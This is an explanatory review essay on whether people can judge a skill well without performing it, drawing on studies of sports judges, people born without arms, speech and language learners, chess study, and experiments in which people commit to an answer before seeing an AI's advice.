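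The close match between finger and muscle doesn't prove that the muscle's readiness helped anyone predict the shot. Players also practise predicting shots, whereas journalists can watch all season without having to predict any. To catch rebounds, players have to guess where other people's shots will go, and they find out within a second whether they were right.

The coaches had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. If former players kept their skill at judging shots, the coaches should have done better than the journalists. Aglioti and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, and with only five people in each, the comparison would have meant little. Nobody had tested the coaches while they were still playing, and they may never have been as good as the professionals. So the study doesn't show that people lose this skill when they stop playing.

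Urgesi, Savonitto and colleagues (2012), in *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball*, assigned adolescents new to volleyball either to practise physically or to watch, and tested how well they predicted where "floating" serves would go. Those who practised became better at predicting from the server's body, while those who watched improved only at predicting from the ball's early flight. Similarly, adult athletes and supporters both predicted better than novices from the ball's flight, but only the athletes could predict from the server's body.

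These results support the claim that performing a movement teaches people something about predicting its outcome that watching doesn't. But a judge usually sees the whole performance before giving a score. In the basketball study, the players had no significant lead over the coaches and journalists on the longest clip, when anyone could see where the ball was going. A judge of finished work may have little use for a skill whose main benefit is knowing the result early. The skill would be more useful where the result never becomes obvious, as when a judge must decide whether a gymnast's knees were straight.

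### Gymnastics judges who can and can't do the skill

In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera asked 58 gymnastics judges to rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could do the skill themselves rated it more accurately than those who couldn't. Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues (2023) write in *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* that these judges were better at detecting errors in joint angles. They also describe a trampoline study in which experience as an athlete mattered more to accuracy than experience of judging or watching.

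Pizzera and colleagues didn't find the same advantage when they tested 35 judges on 21 vaults in 2018. Judges with a higher licence scored the vaults better than those with a lower one, but judges who could perform the vault did no better than those who couldn't. Ziv, Lidor and colleagues (2020) report in *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* that the judges who could perform the vault looked more often at the gymnasts' legs and kept their eyes still for longer, whereas judges with higher licences looked more often at the head and arms.

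The second study was smaller and could have missed a modest advantage. Experience performing a skill may also help more in judging the beam than the vault, which lasts about four seconds. But the beam result is open to doubt too, because people who can do a difficult skill have probably spent years in gyms watching many others attempt it and hearing coaches correct them. The higher-licensed judges' advantage is open to a similar doubt, because licensing may select good judges as well as train them.

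Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas compared experience of performing a movement with experience of judging it in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics* (2012). They recruited 23 licensed judges who had never been able to do a handspring on the vault, and 23 sports students who could do one but had never judged. Both groups scored 20 handsprings from 0 to 8. The students' scores averaged about a point lower, but the two groups ranked the vaults in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. Heinen and colleagues concluded that either kind of experience can equip a person to judge.

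The students' lower scores may only reflect a stricter standard, so they are not a serious objection. A bigger problem is that the study had no correct scores to compare with either group's. It also didn't test people with neither kind of experience. If the best and worst vaults were obvious, the averaged scores of 23 complete beginners might have ranked the vaults similarly. The judges had some basic experience of gymnastics too.

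The two groups may have reached similar rankings in different ways. Nine measurements of particular moments, such as take-off speed and the angle at which the gymnast met the vault, explained 68% of the variation in the judges' scores and 41% in the students', after correction for the number of measurements. The students' scores were more closely related to how much the whole movement resembled a model handspring. With only 20 vaults, nine measurements can easily seem to explain more than they do. But it makes sense that judges attend to the points listed in their rulebook, while performers go by the overall shape of the movement.

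Experience of playing rugby was not enough to make people as accurate as referees at judging scrums. Ziv and colleagues describe a study by Moore and colleagues in which referees and players watched videos of scrums, where the two packs of forwards push against each other, and chose one of four decisions. Elite and trainee referees were right 53% to 58% of the time, while experienced players who had never refereed were right 39% of the time. The players knew what being in a scrum is like but hadn't practised deciding which side had broken the rules.

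Even specialists can miss most errors when the task is hard. In a study of rhythmic gymnastics that Ziv and colleagues also review, judges watched five gymnasts perform together. International judges reported about 40% of the errors, while national and novice judges reported about 20%.

### Brain activity in experienced judges

*Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study that looked for signs of motor simulation in 49 judges of aerobic gymnastics. Twenty-three held international licences and had judged for 14.5 years on average, and 26 held a Chinese national licence and had judged for two. They watched 60 three-second clips twice, once to score the difficulty of the movement and once to score its execution, while a cap shone near-infrared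 light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity.

The international judges were right more often than the less experienced judges, by about eight percentage points for execution and ten for difficulty. Their brains were more active when they scored execution than when they scored difficulty, at two measuring points over areas involved in movement and bodily sensation. The less experienced judges showed the opposite pattern. This would fit the idea that experienced judges draw on motor simulation when they assess the quality of a movement, but not when they recognise its difficulty category.

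But that interpretation goes well beyond the data. Yin and colleagues compared judges by their years of judging and don't report who had been a gymnast, so the study can't show what performing contributes. The international judges were also 14 years older on average. Among the international judges, activity at these two points had no significant relationship with accuracy, though it should have if simulation made them better judges. The "right" scores came from three other international judges, so some of the experts' lead may reflect shared scoring habits.

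### People who were born without arms

All these performers had also seen a great deal of their sport, and all the non-performers had bodies that could at least attempt the movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared eight people born without normal upper limbs, who could never have learned to simulate a normal arm movement, with 27 people of similar age. Three of the eight had no arms, and the others had partial limbs, such as hands attached close to the shoulder. Earlier research suggests that the motor areas of the brain don't represent limbs missing from birth, and that they use the space for neighbouring body parts instead.

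In the first experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 familiar arm actions, such as playing the guitar. They saw a third of a second of each action, then slightly longer versions, and guessed the action after each one. In the second, an actor shown only as 12 moving dots performed 20 arm actions and 20 actions that people can recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards. The third showed the second experiment's 20 arm actions as ordinary videos.

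| | Born without normal arms | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Versions needed to recognise an arm action in ordinary video (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions recognised in ordinary video, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The two rows on dots leave out the eighth person, who was also born without legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

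In ordinary videos, people who had never played a guitar with their hands recognised someone miming guitar playing from about 0.9 seconds of movement, as quickly as anyone else. This refutes the strong version of the theory, that observers need motor simulation to recognise actions efficiently. When the movements were shown only as dots, the same people had trouble with arm actions in particular. They knew these actions, since they recognised nearly all of them in ordinary video.

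Vannuscorps and Caramazza explain the difference by proposing that simulation is a backup to the normal way of recognising actions. Normally, the visual system breaks a movement down into postures and motions and matches these to a stored description of a known action, which is fast and needs no simulation. If the match fails, simulation can keep the movement in memory after the visual impression fades, much as repeating a phone number helps people remember it. It can also let observers work out what they would be doing if they moved like that. Some people with brain damage who can't recognise letters by sight can identify them by tracing their shapes, which seems to work in a similar way.

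The evidence that motor experience serves as a backup is weaker than the evidence that people can judge movement without it. In an earlier study of five of the same people, three had trouble with arm actions shown as dots but two did not, and the researchers concluded that vision alone was enough even with such poor displays. They changed their minds after testing three more people and reanalysing the results. Individuals still differed widely, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that some may have been more familiar with certain actions. People with arms have also spent their lives seeing their own arms move, which gives them visual as well as motor experience.

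People born without arms may have developed unusually good vision for arm movements to compensate, in which case everyone else might still rely on simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this unlikely, partly because some people who lose motor abilities later in life can still recognise actions. They cite a patient, J.R., whose ability to perform actions declined over three years as disease destroyed the brain areas that control movement. J.R. went on recognising actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people. This is evidence from only one patient, and recognising familiar actions is much easier than spotting a fault in a routine.

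### Whether subtle errors are like moving dots

Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect simulation to help in difficult real-life conditions too, such as when an action is unfamiliar or partly hidden. Subtle errors may belong with these cases, though this is conjecture. A small fault may last a fraction of a second and match nothing the judge has stored, so simulating the movement in one's own body might be the best way to notice it. This would explain why performing helped judges detect errors in joint angles on the beam, and why the basketball players' lead over the other groups was greatest while the shooter's body was the only information available.

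The comparison between the dots and subtle errors could also be misleading. The dots made familiar actions hard to identify, but a judge watching a slightly flawed handspring recognises it as a handspring at once. The normal route hasn't failed, so the backup may never be used. The vault study also counts against the conjecture, unless most of the errors in it were easy to see.

Researchers could test this by showing judges performances with known errors of different sizes. If the conjecture is right, judges who can perform the skill should have a large advantage on the smallest errors and little or none on obvious ones. Slow-motion replay should also narrow the gap, because it would give judges who have never performed the skill the extra time that the other judges get from simulation.

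## Producing and understanding language: how far one can exist without the other

Most people learn to speak and to understand speech at about the same time, but some only learn to understand it. They include children with a condition that prevents them from speaking, and adults who grew up hearing a language at home but always answered in another. Their abilities show how much people can learn about a language from listening alone. However, understanding a sentence is easier than judging it, because a listener can get the message without noticing that a word ending is wrong. Tests of whether people can spot such mistakes are therefore closer to a reviewer's work than tests of comprehension.

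### The motor theory of speech perception

According to the motor theory of speech perception, people recognise speech sounds by working out which movements of the mouth the speaker intended. Alvin Liberman and his colleagues arrived at this idea in the 1950s through experiments with synthetic speech. They found that one consonant can correspond to very different sounds. Part of the sound that identifies the consonant rises in pitch before one vowel and falls before another. Played alone, the two pieces sound like different chirps, but people hear the same consonant when each is played within its syllable.

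A consonant sounds different before different vowels because speakers start shaping the vowel while they are still making the consonant. The intended movement for the consonant stays the same, so Liberman proposed that listeners perceive that intended movement.

Listeners then need some way to get from the sound back to the movement. In the early version of the theory, they learn to do this by speaking. They hear the sounds their own movements make, come to associate the two, and later understand others by silently mimicking them. If that were right, nobody could learn to hear speech properly without practice at producing it.

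Liberman and Mattingly (1985), in *The motor theory of speech perception revised*, abandoned this part of the theory partly because some people who had been unable to control their speech organs since birth could still perceive speech. Babies who can't yet talk also seem to sort speech sounds much as adults do. Until they are about one, they can tell apart foreign sounds that the adults around them confuse. Liberman and Mattingly concluded that the link between hearing and speaking is innate. They suggested that the brain has a built-in model of the vocal tract, which computes what sounds various movements would make and finds the movements that fit what the listener heard.

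Even in the best-known theory that ties speech perception to production, perception no longer depends on practice at production. Researchers still disagree about how far speech perception depends on hearing alone and how far it also uses information about movement (Redford, 2023, *Acoustic Theories of Speech Perception*).

### Children who understand speech but can't speak

In 1962 Eric Lenneberg, who studied the biology of language, described a boy who had never been able to coordinate his vocal muscles well enough to speak. *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children* (Stromswold and Lichtenstein, 2017) reviews the case. The boy never babbled as a baby. Later he grunted when he gestured and made noises like yodelling when he played. His IQ was somewhat below average, but he had no difficulty understanding what people said.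 He could answer questions with complex grammar. He could also follow tape-recorded instructions, so he wasn't relying on the speaker's face or gestures.

Stromswold and Lichtenstein tested a second boy, whose difficulty was in planning speech movements, not in his muscles. When he was three years and five months old, they showed him 44 pictures of things with similar names, such as a coat and a goat, and asked him to point to each one as they named it. He got 42 right; guessing among the similar names would have given him about 12. He chose a picture of a door for "hall" and a crying eye for "sore". Both mistakes suggest that he misunderstood the word or the picture, not that he misheard the sounds.

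This boy's case is harder for the revised motor theory to explain than Lenneberg's case. Liberman and Mattingly argue that a single system handles both speaking and listening. Poor muscle control would leave that system intact, but a problem with planning speech might be expected to damage it. They could reply that the boy's system chose the right movements and something went wrong afterwards.

Neither boy had to find mistakes. A 1990 study by Bishop, Brown and Robson, which Stromswold and Lichtenstein also review, tested this in children with cerebral palsy who had little or no intelligible speech. The children heard the name of a picture, sometimes with one sound changed, and had to judge whether it was correct. They did as well as the comparison children, so they could catch a small error in words they couldn't produce, at least when the words were familiar.

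Other studies do find a connection. Children who say "wabbit" for "rabbit" tend to hear a less distinct boundary between *r* and *w*. In a study of four children with planning difficulties, all four did little better than chance at recognising rhymes. But a child who can't hear a distinction will probably struggle to pronounce it, so the trouble hearing it may have come first. Stromswold and Lichtenstein argue that even a few children with normal perception and no speech count strongly against theories that base perception on production. Such children refute the claim that people must speak to perceive speech, but they don't rule out that speaking helps.

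Stromswold and Lichtenstein looked for a weaker connection by testing 28 children aged three to five with no speech problems. The children picked the right picture out of four for 63% of the words they heard, and pronounced the important part of the same words correctly 85% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for age, children who pronounced more words correctly were not significantly better at recognising them. In 87 of 1,260 cases a child got the same word wrong on both tests, compared with about 70 expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. Only nine of the 87 involved the same mistake, such as hearing "robe" as "rope" and also saying it that way. With 28 children, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

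### What speaking and listening share

Studies by Gregory Hickok and colleagues, cited by Stromswold and Lichtenstein, found that adults who lose the ability to speak after a brain injury can often still perceive speech normally. But experiments with brain stimulation suggest that movement areas play some part in perceiving speech. In 2009 Alessandro D'Ausilio and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the areas that control the lips or the tongue while people listened to syllables in noise. Stimulating the lip area made people faster at recognising sounds made with the lips, such as *b*, and stimulating the tongue area did the same for sounds made with the tongue, such as *d*. This fits the idea that motor knowledge is a backup when perception is difficult, as it seemed to be when people born without arms tried to recognise arm actions from moving dots.

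Grammar offers better evidence that speaking and understanding have something in common. People with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, speak slowly and with effort, and often leave out word endings and small grammatical words. Doctors had long thought these patients understood speech fairly well. In *Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension*, Caramazza and Zurif (1976) tested whether the patients were using grammar to understand it.

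Some sentences in the test could be understood from the meanings of their words alone. In "The bone that the dog is chewing is old", for example, only the dog can be doing the chewing. In others, such as "The horse that the cow is following is brown", either animal could be following the other, and only the grammar shows which one is. The patients with Broca's aphasia coped with the first kind but had trouble with the second. They had apparently been guessing from word meanings, which usually goes unnoticed in everyday conversation because most sentences describe something plausible.

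Many researchers concluded that speaking and understanding draw on the same knowledge of grammar, and that the brain injury had damaged it. But Bates, Friederici and Wulfeck (1987) later found that patients who don't leave out word endings when speaking can also have trouble using them to understand language. Word endings may simply be easy to lose after many kinds of brain damage.

In 1983 Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran asked patients with agrammatic aphasia to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The patients did surprisingly well, although they spoke ungrammatically and had trouble working out who did what in some sentences. So people can lose much of their ability to produce grammatical sentences and still notice when a sentence breaks the rules. But these patients had spoken normally for years before they fell ill, so speaking may have been necessary to acquire this skill, even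 if it wasn't necessary to keep it. Brain damage also differs from lack of practice. An injury may harm both speaking and understanding because they share part of the brain, which wouldn't show that practice at one maintains the other.

### People who understand a language but barely speak it

Receptive bilinguals understand a language but speak little or none of it. Many grew up in families that used the language at home. They resemble people who review work but don't produce it, since they have heard many sentences and produced very few.

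In *Grammar without speech production*, Sherkina-Lieber, Perez-Leroux and Johns (2011) studied Inuit receptive bilinguals who understand Labrador Inuttitut, an endangered dialect of Inuktitut. They asked the participants to judge whether sentences were grammatical. For a thesis on the same population, *Comprehension of Labrador Inuttitut Functional Morphology by Receptive Bilinguals*, Sherkina-Lieber gave eight fluent bilinguals, 17 receptive bilinguals and three low-proficiency receptive bilinguals a similar judgement test and another on the meaning of word endings.

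Inuttitut packs a lot of grammar into endings. A verb can carry separate endings for tense, for negation and for who is acting, and these have to come in a fixed order. Nouns can carry case endings, which show a noun's role in the sentence, much as English distinguishes "he" from "him". Sherkina-Lieber and colleagues tested several kinds of error:

| Error | A rough English parallel | How receptive bilinguals did |
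|---|---|---|
| Endings in the wrong order | "care-ness-less" for "carelessness" | Close to correct when the error involved the main agreement ending, and fairly good otherwise |
| An ending that doesn't belong, or has the wrong number | "the dogs barks" | Fairly good |
| A missing case ending | "I saw he" for "I saw him" | Worst |

The receptive bilinguals noticed errors less reliably than the fluent bilinguals did. Those with low proficiency noticed only violations of the most basic rules. Still, people who hardly spoke the language could detect several kinds of grammatical error, and they did nearly as well as anyone could be expected to on the core rules for the order of parts within a verb.

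Their difficulty with missing endings makes sense if they listen mainly for meaning. A jumbled word sounds odd, but a missing ending leaves nothing odd to hear, and the listener can usually tell from the situation who did what. Speakers, however, have to supply the ending every time they use a noun that needs one.

However, the difficulty may have nothing to do with speaking. Sherkina-Lieber and Murasugi (2015) cite evidence from Korean, Russian and Inuktitut that people who grew up with a minority language at home tend to have trouble with case endings, in production as well as comprehension. Speaking such a language evidently doesn't guarantee mastery of its case endings. The fluent bilinguals had probably also heard more Inuttitut, and the study can't separate the effect of hearing more from the effect of speaking.

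Receptive bilinguals also differ in their histories. Some may have spoken the language as small children and then stopped, while others may never have spoken it. Sherkina-Lieber argued in 2020 that researchers had paid too little attention to such differences in how people came to understand a language, according to *Marina Sherkina-Lieber*, a list of her work from the publisher John Benjamins. A good score from someone who once spoke the language wouldn't show that listening was enough to acquire the skill, because they may have retained it from when they spoke. Research on people who learned Spanish at school and then stopped using it is better suited to questions about retention.

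### Learning a language by speaking or by judging

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Hopman and MacDonald (2018), in *Production Practice During Language Learning Improves Comprehension*, taught English speakers an invented language about aliens and randomly assigned them to practise either producing or understanding it.

The language had 20 words, which could form 432 full sentences of seven words each. Four of the seven words had to take the same ending, which showed whether there were one or two aliens and whether they were scary or kind. Participants heard the language but never saw it in writing.

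Both groups spent part of the training watching pictures and listening to descriptions. In between, they practised in different ways:

1. People in the production group saw a picture and described it aloud.
2. People in the comprehension group saw a picture, heard a description and decided whether the two matched. They then learned whether they were right.
3. Both groups finally saw the picture again and heard the correct description.

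The comprehension group was therefore practising a kind of judging, with immediate feedback. Afterwards both groups took the same tests. In one, they heard a description and chose which of two pictures it fitted. In another, they heard 124 sentences, some with words in the wrong order or endings that didn't agree, and had to decide as quickly as possible whether each was grammatical.

The production group did better on the tests even though its members had never done a comprehension exercise. *How talking more can make you better at listening* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2018) reports that they were more accurate and much faster, and EL Gazette (2018) reports that they answered up to half a second sooner. The groups did equally well on a test of single words, so a larger vocabulary doesn't explain the difference.

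This experiment is close to ideal for testing whether producing language helps beginners learn to judge it. Both groups heard the right answer after every attempt, so if feedback were the only advantage of producing, the production group should have had little or no lead. The production group's feedback was perhaps slightly richer, because people could compare their own sentence with the correct one and hear exactly where they had gone wrong. In a separate study, Hopman and Martin Zettersten reported that immediate feedback is critical for learning from production.

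Hopman and MacDonald's explanation relies on the difference between recall and recognition. To describe a picture, people have to retrieve the words and endings from memory, and retrieving something strengthens the memory of it more than recognising it does. Speaking also demands more attention and requires people to choose what to say. In this language, a speaker has to produce the right ending on all four words that carry it, while a listener can get the ending's full meaning from just one of them.

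If retrieval is what helps, learners might do as well by silently recalling each description before hearing it. A reviewer could similarly write down what a program should do, and which cases it has to handle, before reading the code. The experiment didn't include a group that retrieved without speaking, so it can't show whether silent recall would be enough.

The study was also fairly small, with 52 people in each group after the researchers excluded 18 who had learned too few words. Including those 18 didn't change the results. Hopman, MacDonald and a colleague recommend at least 70 people per group for future experiments of this kind. Keppenne, Hopman and Jackson have since used the method to teach the grammatical gender of German nouns, and again found that production practice improved comprehension. This second result makes a fluke less likely, although Hopman was involved in both studies.

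Researchers who study language teaching have often concluded the opposite, that comprehension practice is better for learning grammar. Part of the disagreement may come from what they count as production. A meta-analysis by Shintani, Li and Ellis included everything from mechanical drills to free speech, and repeating a pattern in a drill requires little retrieval. Many comprehension exercises in that research also resembled the comprehension tests that followed, which would have favoured the students who had practised them.

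It is also unclear how far the benefit extends. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Balancing Speaking and Listening for Language Learning*, Hopman and MacDonald next wanted to find out whether it carries over to words that learners haven't met, which they call the "gold standard" for showing that people can generalise. Their participants were also beginners. A fluent speaker has already retrieved the common endings many thousands of times and may gain little from retrieving them again.

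Practice at producing language probably sharpens beginners' ability to notice fine errors, but it isn't necessary for noticing every kind of error. The children with cerebral palsy noticed a single wrong sound without being able to speak, perhaps because a listener has to hear such differences to tell "coat" from "goat". People can understand a sentence without attending to a redundant ending, so listening gives them less reason to learn it. Producing may therefore help most with details that people can miss and still follow the work. A missing safety check in a program could be one of these, since a reader can understand everything the program does without noticing that the check is missing.

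## Study without performance: chess players and master games

Chess players do much of their training by studying other people's games. A student who works through an old grandmaster game alone has no opponent, no clock and no result. Serious players spend up to four hours a day on such study, according to Ericsson (2006). If it builds skill as effectively as playing does, people may learn a great deal from finished work. Whether reviewers could learn in the same way depends on what the student does with the game.

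### How to study a master game

Anders Ericsson was the psychologist best known for the idea of deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve particular aspects of performance. His account of studying a master game amounts to this:

1. The student plays through the game to some point and keeps the next move covered.
2. The student picks out promising moves, works out where each would lead and chooses one.
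3. The student uncovers the master's move.
4. If the two moves differ, the student analyses the position until the reason becomes clear, and then goes on to the next move.

When a student's move differs from the master's, Ericsson treats the difference as a sign that the student overlooked something in the position. The student can then correct that weakness without disturbing the rest of what they know. A 40-move game offers up to 40 decisions, and the student can check each one within minutes. A tournament player makes as many decisions, but the only certain feedback is the result, and players can win despite several bad moves.

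### Hours of study and hours of play

A chess player's rating rises with a win and falls with a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Experts have ratings above 2000, and grandmasters usually above 2500. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Chess Expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) asked two samples of players, 229 and 180 people, to estimate the hours they had spent on various chess activities over their careers. Hours of serious solitary study predicted ratings better than tournament play or formal lessons did, and their correlations with ratings were 0.54 and 0.48 in the two samples. Grandmasters had studied alone for about 5,000 hours in their first ten years of serious chess, nearly five times as long as intermediate players.

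Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed the data for the 377 players whose peak rating was known. Before reaching that peak, a typical player had spent roughly 2,600 hours on study and 2,800 in tournaments. Players who studied more also tended to play more, so Burgoyne and colleagues estimated the contribution of each activity while holding the other, and lessons, constant. Ten times as much study was associated with 234 more rating points, and ten times as much tournament play with only 56 more. The standardised weights were 0.45 for study and 0.10 for tournament play.

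Two other studies suggest the opposite. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed 104 players in Argentina for *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*. *Beyond Born versus Made* (Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016) reports that Robert Howard surveyed 533 players online in 2012.

| | Correlation of rating with study alone | Correlation of rating with playing |
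|---|---|---|
| Burgoyne and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.43 (hours in tournaments) |
| Gobet and Campitelli | 0.42 | 0.54 (all practice with others) |
| Howard | 0.33 | 0.62 (number of tournament games) |

The Argentinian result doesn't show that performing teaches more than study. The difference between its two correlations could easily be chance, and "practice with others" included studying together as well as tournament games. Even after a tournament game, the two players often analyse it together, and a weaker player can learn a lot from that.

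Howard's figures are harder to dismiss, but playing many games may be a result of skill as well as a cause, since people who win have more reason to enter the next tournament. Ericsson and Moxley (2012) disputed Howard's conclusion that study has little effect among elite players and argued that differences in study are a likely cause of differences in skill.

Practice of any kind leaves much unexplained. Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate practice*, reanalysed six chess studies and corrected the results for unreliable measurement. The correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were perfect:

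$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{practice}}\;\rho_{\text{skill}}}}$$

Here each $\rho$ is the reliability of one measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction raised Charness's correlation from 0.54 to 0.63, so practice explained about 40% of the differences in rating in that sample. The average across the six studies was 34%.

Among 34 Argentinian players who reached master level, one had studied alone for 728 hours by then and another for 16,120. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) object that many such analyses counted practice that wasn't tailored to the individual player, and so underestimated what good practice can do. They may be right, but better-designed practice could be either study or play.

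### Why these data can't settle the question

Few people can accurately recall how many hours they studied chess at fourteen. Strong players may assume they must have worked hard, and weak players may assume they didn't. According to *Beyond Born versus Made*, practice explained 20% of the differences in performance across many fields when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5% when people logged it as they went.

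*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) avoids this problem by using time-stamped records of 44,213 players on Chess.com. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but time spent on activities resembling deliberate practice was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour as playing did. This is the best evidence that chess players gain more from an hour of training than from an hour of play. However, the players chose their own activities, and those who train may also think harder when they play. The advantage might also shrink if players spent most of their time training.

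Someone who only studies chess has no rating, because ratings come from games against other people. Such a person can't appear in any of these studies, however well they judge a position, and records of practice can't fix that. Nine of the Argentinian players reported no solitary study, but all 34 masters had spent at least 1,612 hours practising with others. The studies therefore suggest that extra study is worth more than extra play to people who already play a lot, but they can't show that study would be enough without play.

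### Judging a chess position

Ratings also measure how well people play, not how well they judge. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international player, came closer to studying judgement by asking players to think aloud while choosing a move. Stronger players saw at once what mattered in the position, while weaker players found it with difficulty or missed it. The stronger players didn't look further ahead. De Groot called their ability "connoisseurship" and thought it came from years of play.

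In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well a master, an intermediate player and a beginner remembered chess positions. The better players remembered more when the position could have come from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They evidently recognised familiar groups of pieces rather than having better memories in general. The same groups appear whether a person is playing a game or studying one, so study could in principle teach them as well as play can.

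In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) measured judgement directly. They showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each. The players scored each position on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White, and the researchers compared these scores with a strong chess program's. Playing strength explained 44% of the variation in how far the players' scores were from the program's. In earlier research by Gobet, the quality of the moves players chose explained only 29% of the variation in playing strength. The two studies used different players and tests, but a chess rating seems to be a reasonable guide to a player's judgement as well as their play.

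However, a rating is not a perfect guide to how well a player judges positions. Some of the remaining 56% is probably measurement error, but some may reflect players who judge positions better or worse than they play. Chassy and colleagues also point out that players evaluate positions constantly, both during games and in training, so the study can't show whether strong players became good at judging positions by playing or by judging. Five seconds is also much less time than most reviewers have.

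### Answering before looking

A student who chooses a move before uncovering the master's is producing work on a small scale, though not performing for anyone. The student has to come up with an answer and then compares it with a better one. Someone who reads the same game with all the moves visible might agree with each one and never discover that they would have played something else. Chess therefore offers some evidence that people can improve without performing, but not that they can improve by passively looking at finished work.

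Even that evidence is indirect, because surveys of "study" don't distinguish players who cover the next move and try to guess it from those who just read. In the data that Burgoyne and colleagues analysed, the number of chess books a player owned correlated with peak rating as strongly as hours of study did (0.58), and players can use a book either way.

Memory experiments give a reason to expect covering the move to help. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people either read pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or produce the second word themselves from the first word, its initial letter and a rule such as "synonym". People remembered the words they had produced better than those they had read, which psychologists call the generation effect. The language experiment by Hopman and MacDonald is consistent with this effect, since learners who described pictures did better than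 those who judged descriptions.

The participants in Slamecka and Graf's experiments nearly always produced the right word, whereas a chess student often picks the wrong move. But Nate Kornell and colleagues found in 2009 that even a wrong guess can help people remember the right answer, as long as they see it soon afterwards. All these experiments tested memory for particular words, though, while a chess player has to judge positions they have never seen and a reviewer has to find errors in new work.

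### Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's

Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Both groups were less likely to follow bad suggestions than people who simply saw a suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

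Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong. They may have become warier of its advice in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, compared doctors who gave their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's with doctors who saw the AI's first. The first group averaged 82% and the second 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so following it would usually have done little harm to a doctor's score. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether giving their own answer first helps people catch an AI's rare mistakes. The EduPanel raters also scored the videos before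 seeing the AI's scores, but that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

These studies measured people's decisions at the time, not what they learned from making them. In 2025, Buçinca and colleagues tested learning in 628 people. Some saw an explanation of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. They later made better decisions on their own than those who saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. This resembles the last step of studying a master game, in which the student works out why their move differs from the master's. Because the AI predicted what people would choose, they could benefit from the comparison without first committing to an answer. Finding out why the answers differ may therefore matter as much as answering first.

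A chess student can usually assume that the master's move is good, but a reviewer has to work out whether an AI's code is good. If the reviewer's own solution differs from the AI's, they know where to look but not which one is wrong. If both contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Covering the answer is therefore likely to teach reviewers most when they practise on cases that someone has already verified.

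In everyday work, producing a complete answer before looking at the AI's would also take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. But a chess student chooses only one move at a time before uncovering the master's. A reviewer could similarly decide in advance only what the riskiest part of a program should do, such as what should happen if a customer clicks the payment button twice.

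## Whether judging others' work and producing one's own improve each other

Teachers who have students comment on each other's essays often hope that commenting will also make the students better writers. If it does, reviewing must exercise some of the abilities that writing uses, which would weaken the argument that people who only review lose their skill for lack of practice. Psychologists have also found that people who do badly at a task tend to be poor judges of how well others do it.

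### Students who gave feedback but got none

Lundstrom and Baker's 2009 experiment grew out of Lundstrom's 2006 thesis, *Teaching Writing Through Peer Revising and Reviewing*. The participants were 91 people learning English in nine writing classes at Brigham Young University. A University of British Columbia blog post, *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)*, describes the procedure. The 45 "givers" read sample essays by learners outside their class and wrote suggestions in the margins, such as how to improve the thesis statement. The 46 "receivers" rewrote the same essays using suggestions already in the margins. Everyone wrote a 30-minute essay before and after the course, and two raters scored each essay out of ten on qualities such as organisation and vocabulary.

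Among the beginners, the givers improved more than the receivers, especially in organisation, development and cohesion. Among the intermediate students, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Lundstrom and Baker then looked separately at the intermediate students taking their first English course in the United States, and in this subgroup the givers did improve more. They suggested that the others had already benefited from peer review in earlier courses. But they hadn't asked the students whether they had, and researchers who divide a group after finding no difference are more likely to find one by chance.

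The beginners' result is also less secure than a sample of 91 students might suggest. Each group contained only two whole classes of beginners, so one unusually good teacher could have produced the difference. The receivers also had the odd task of revising a stranger's essay by following someone else's instructions. The givers had to find the weakness and think of a remedy, which already involves a little producing.

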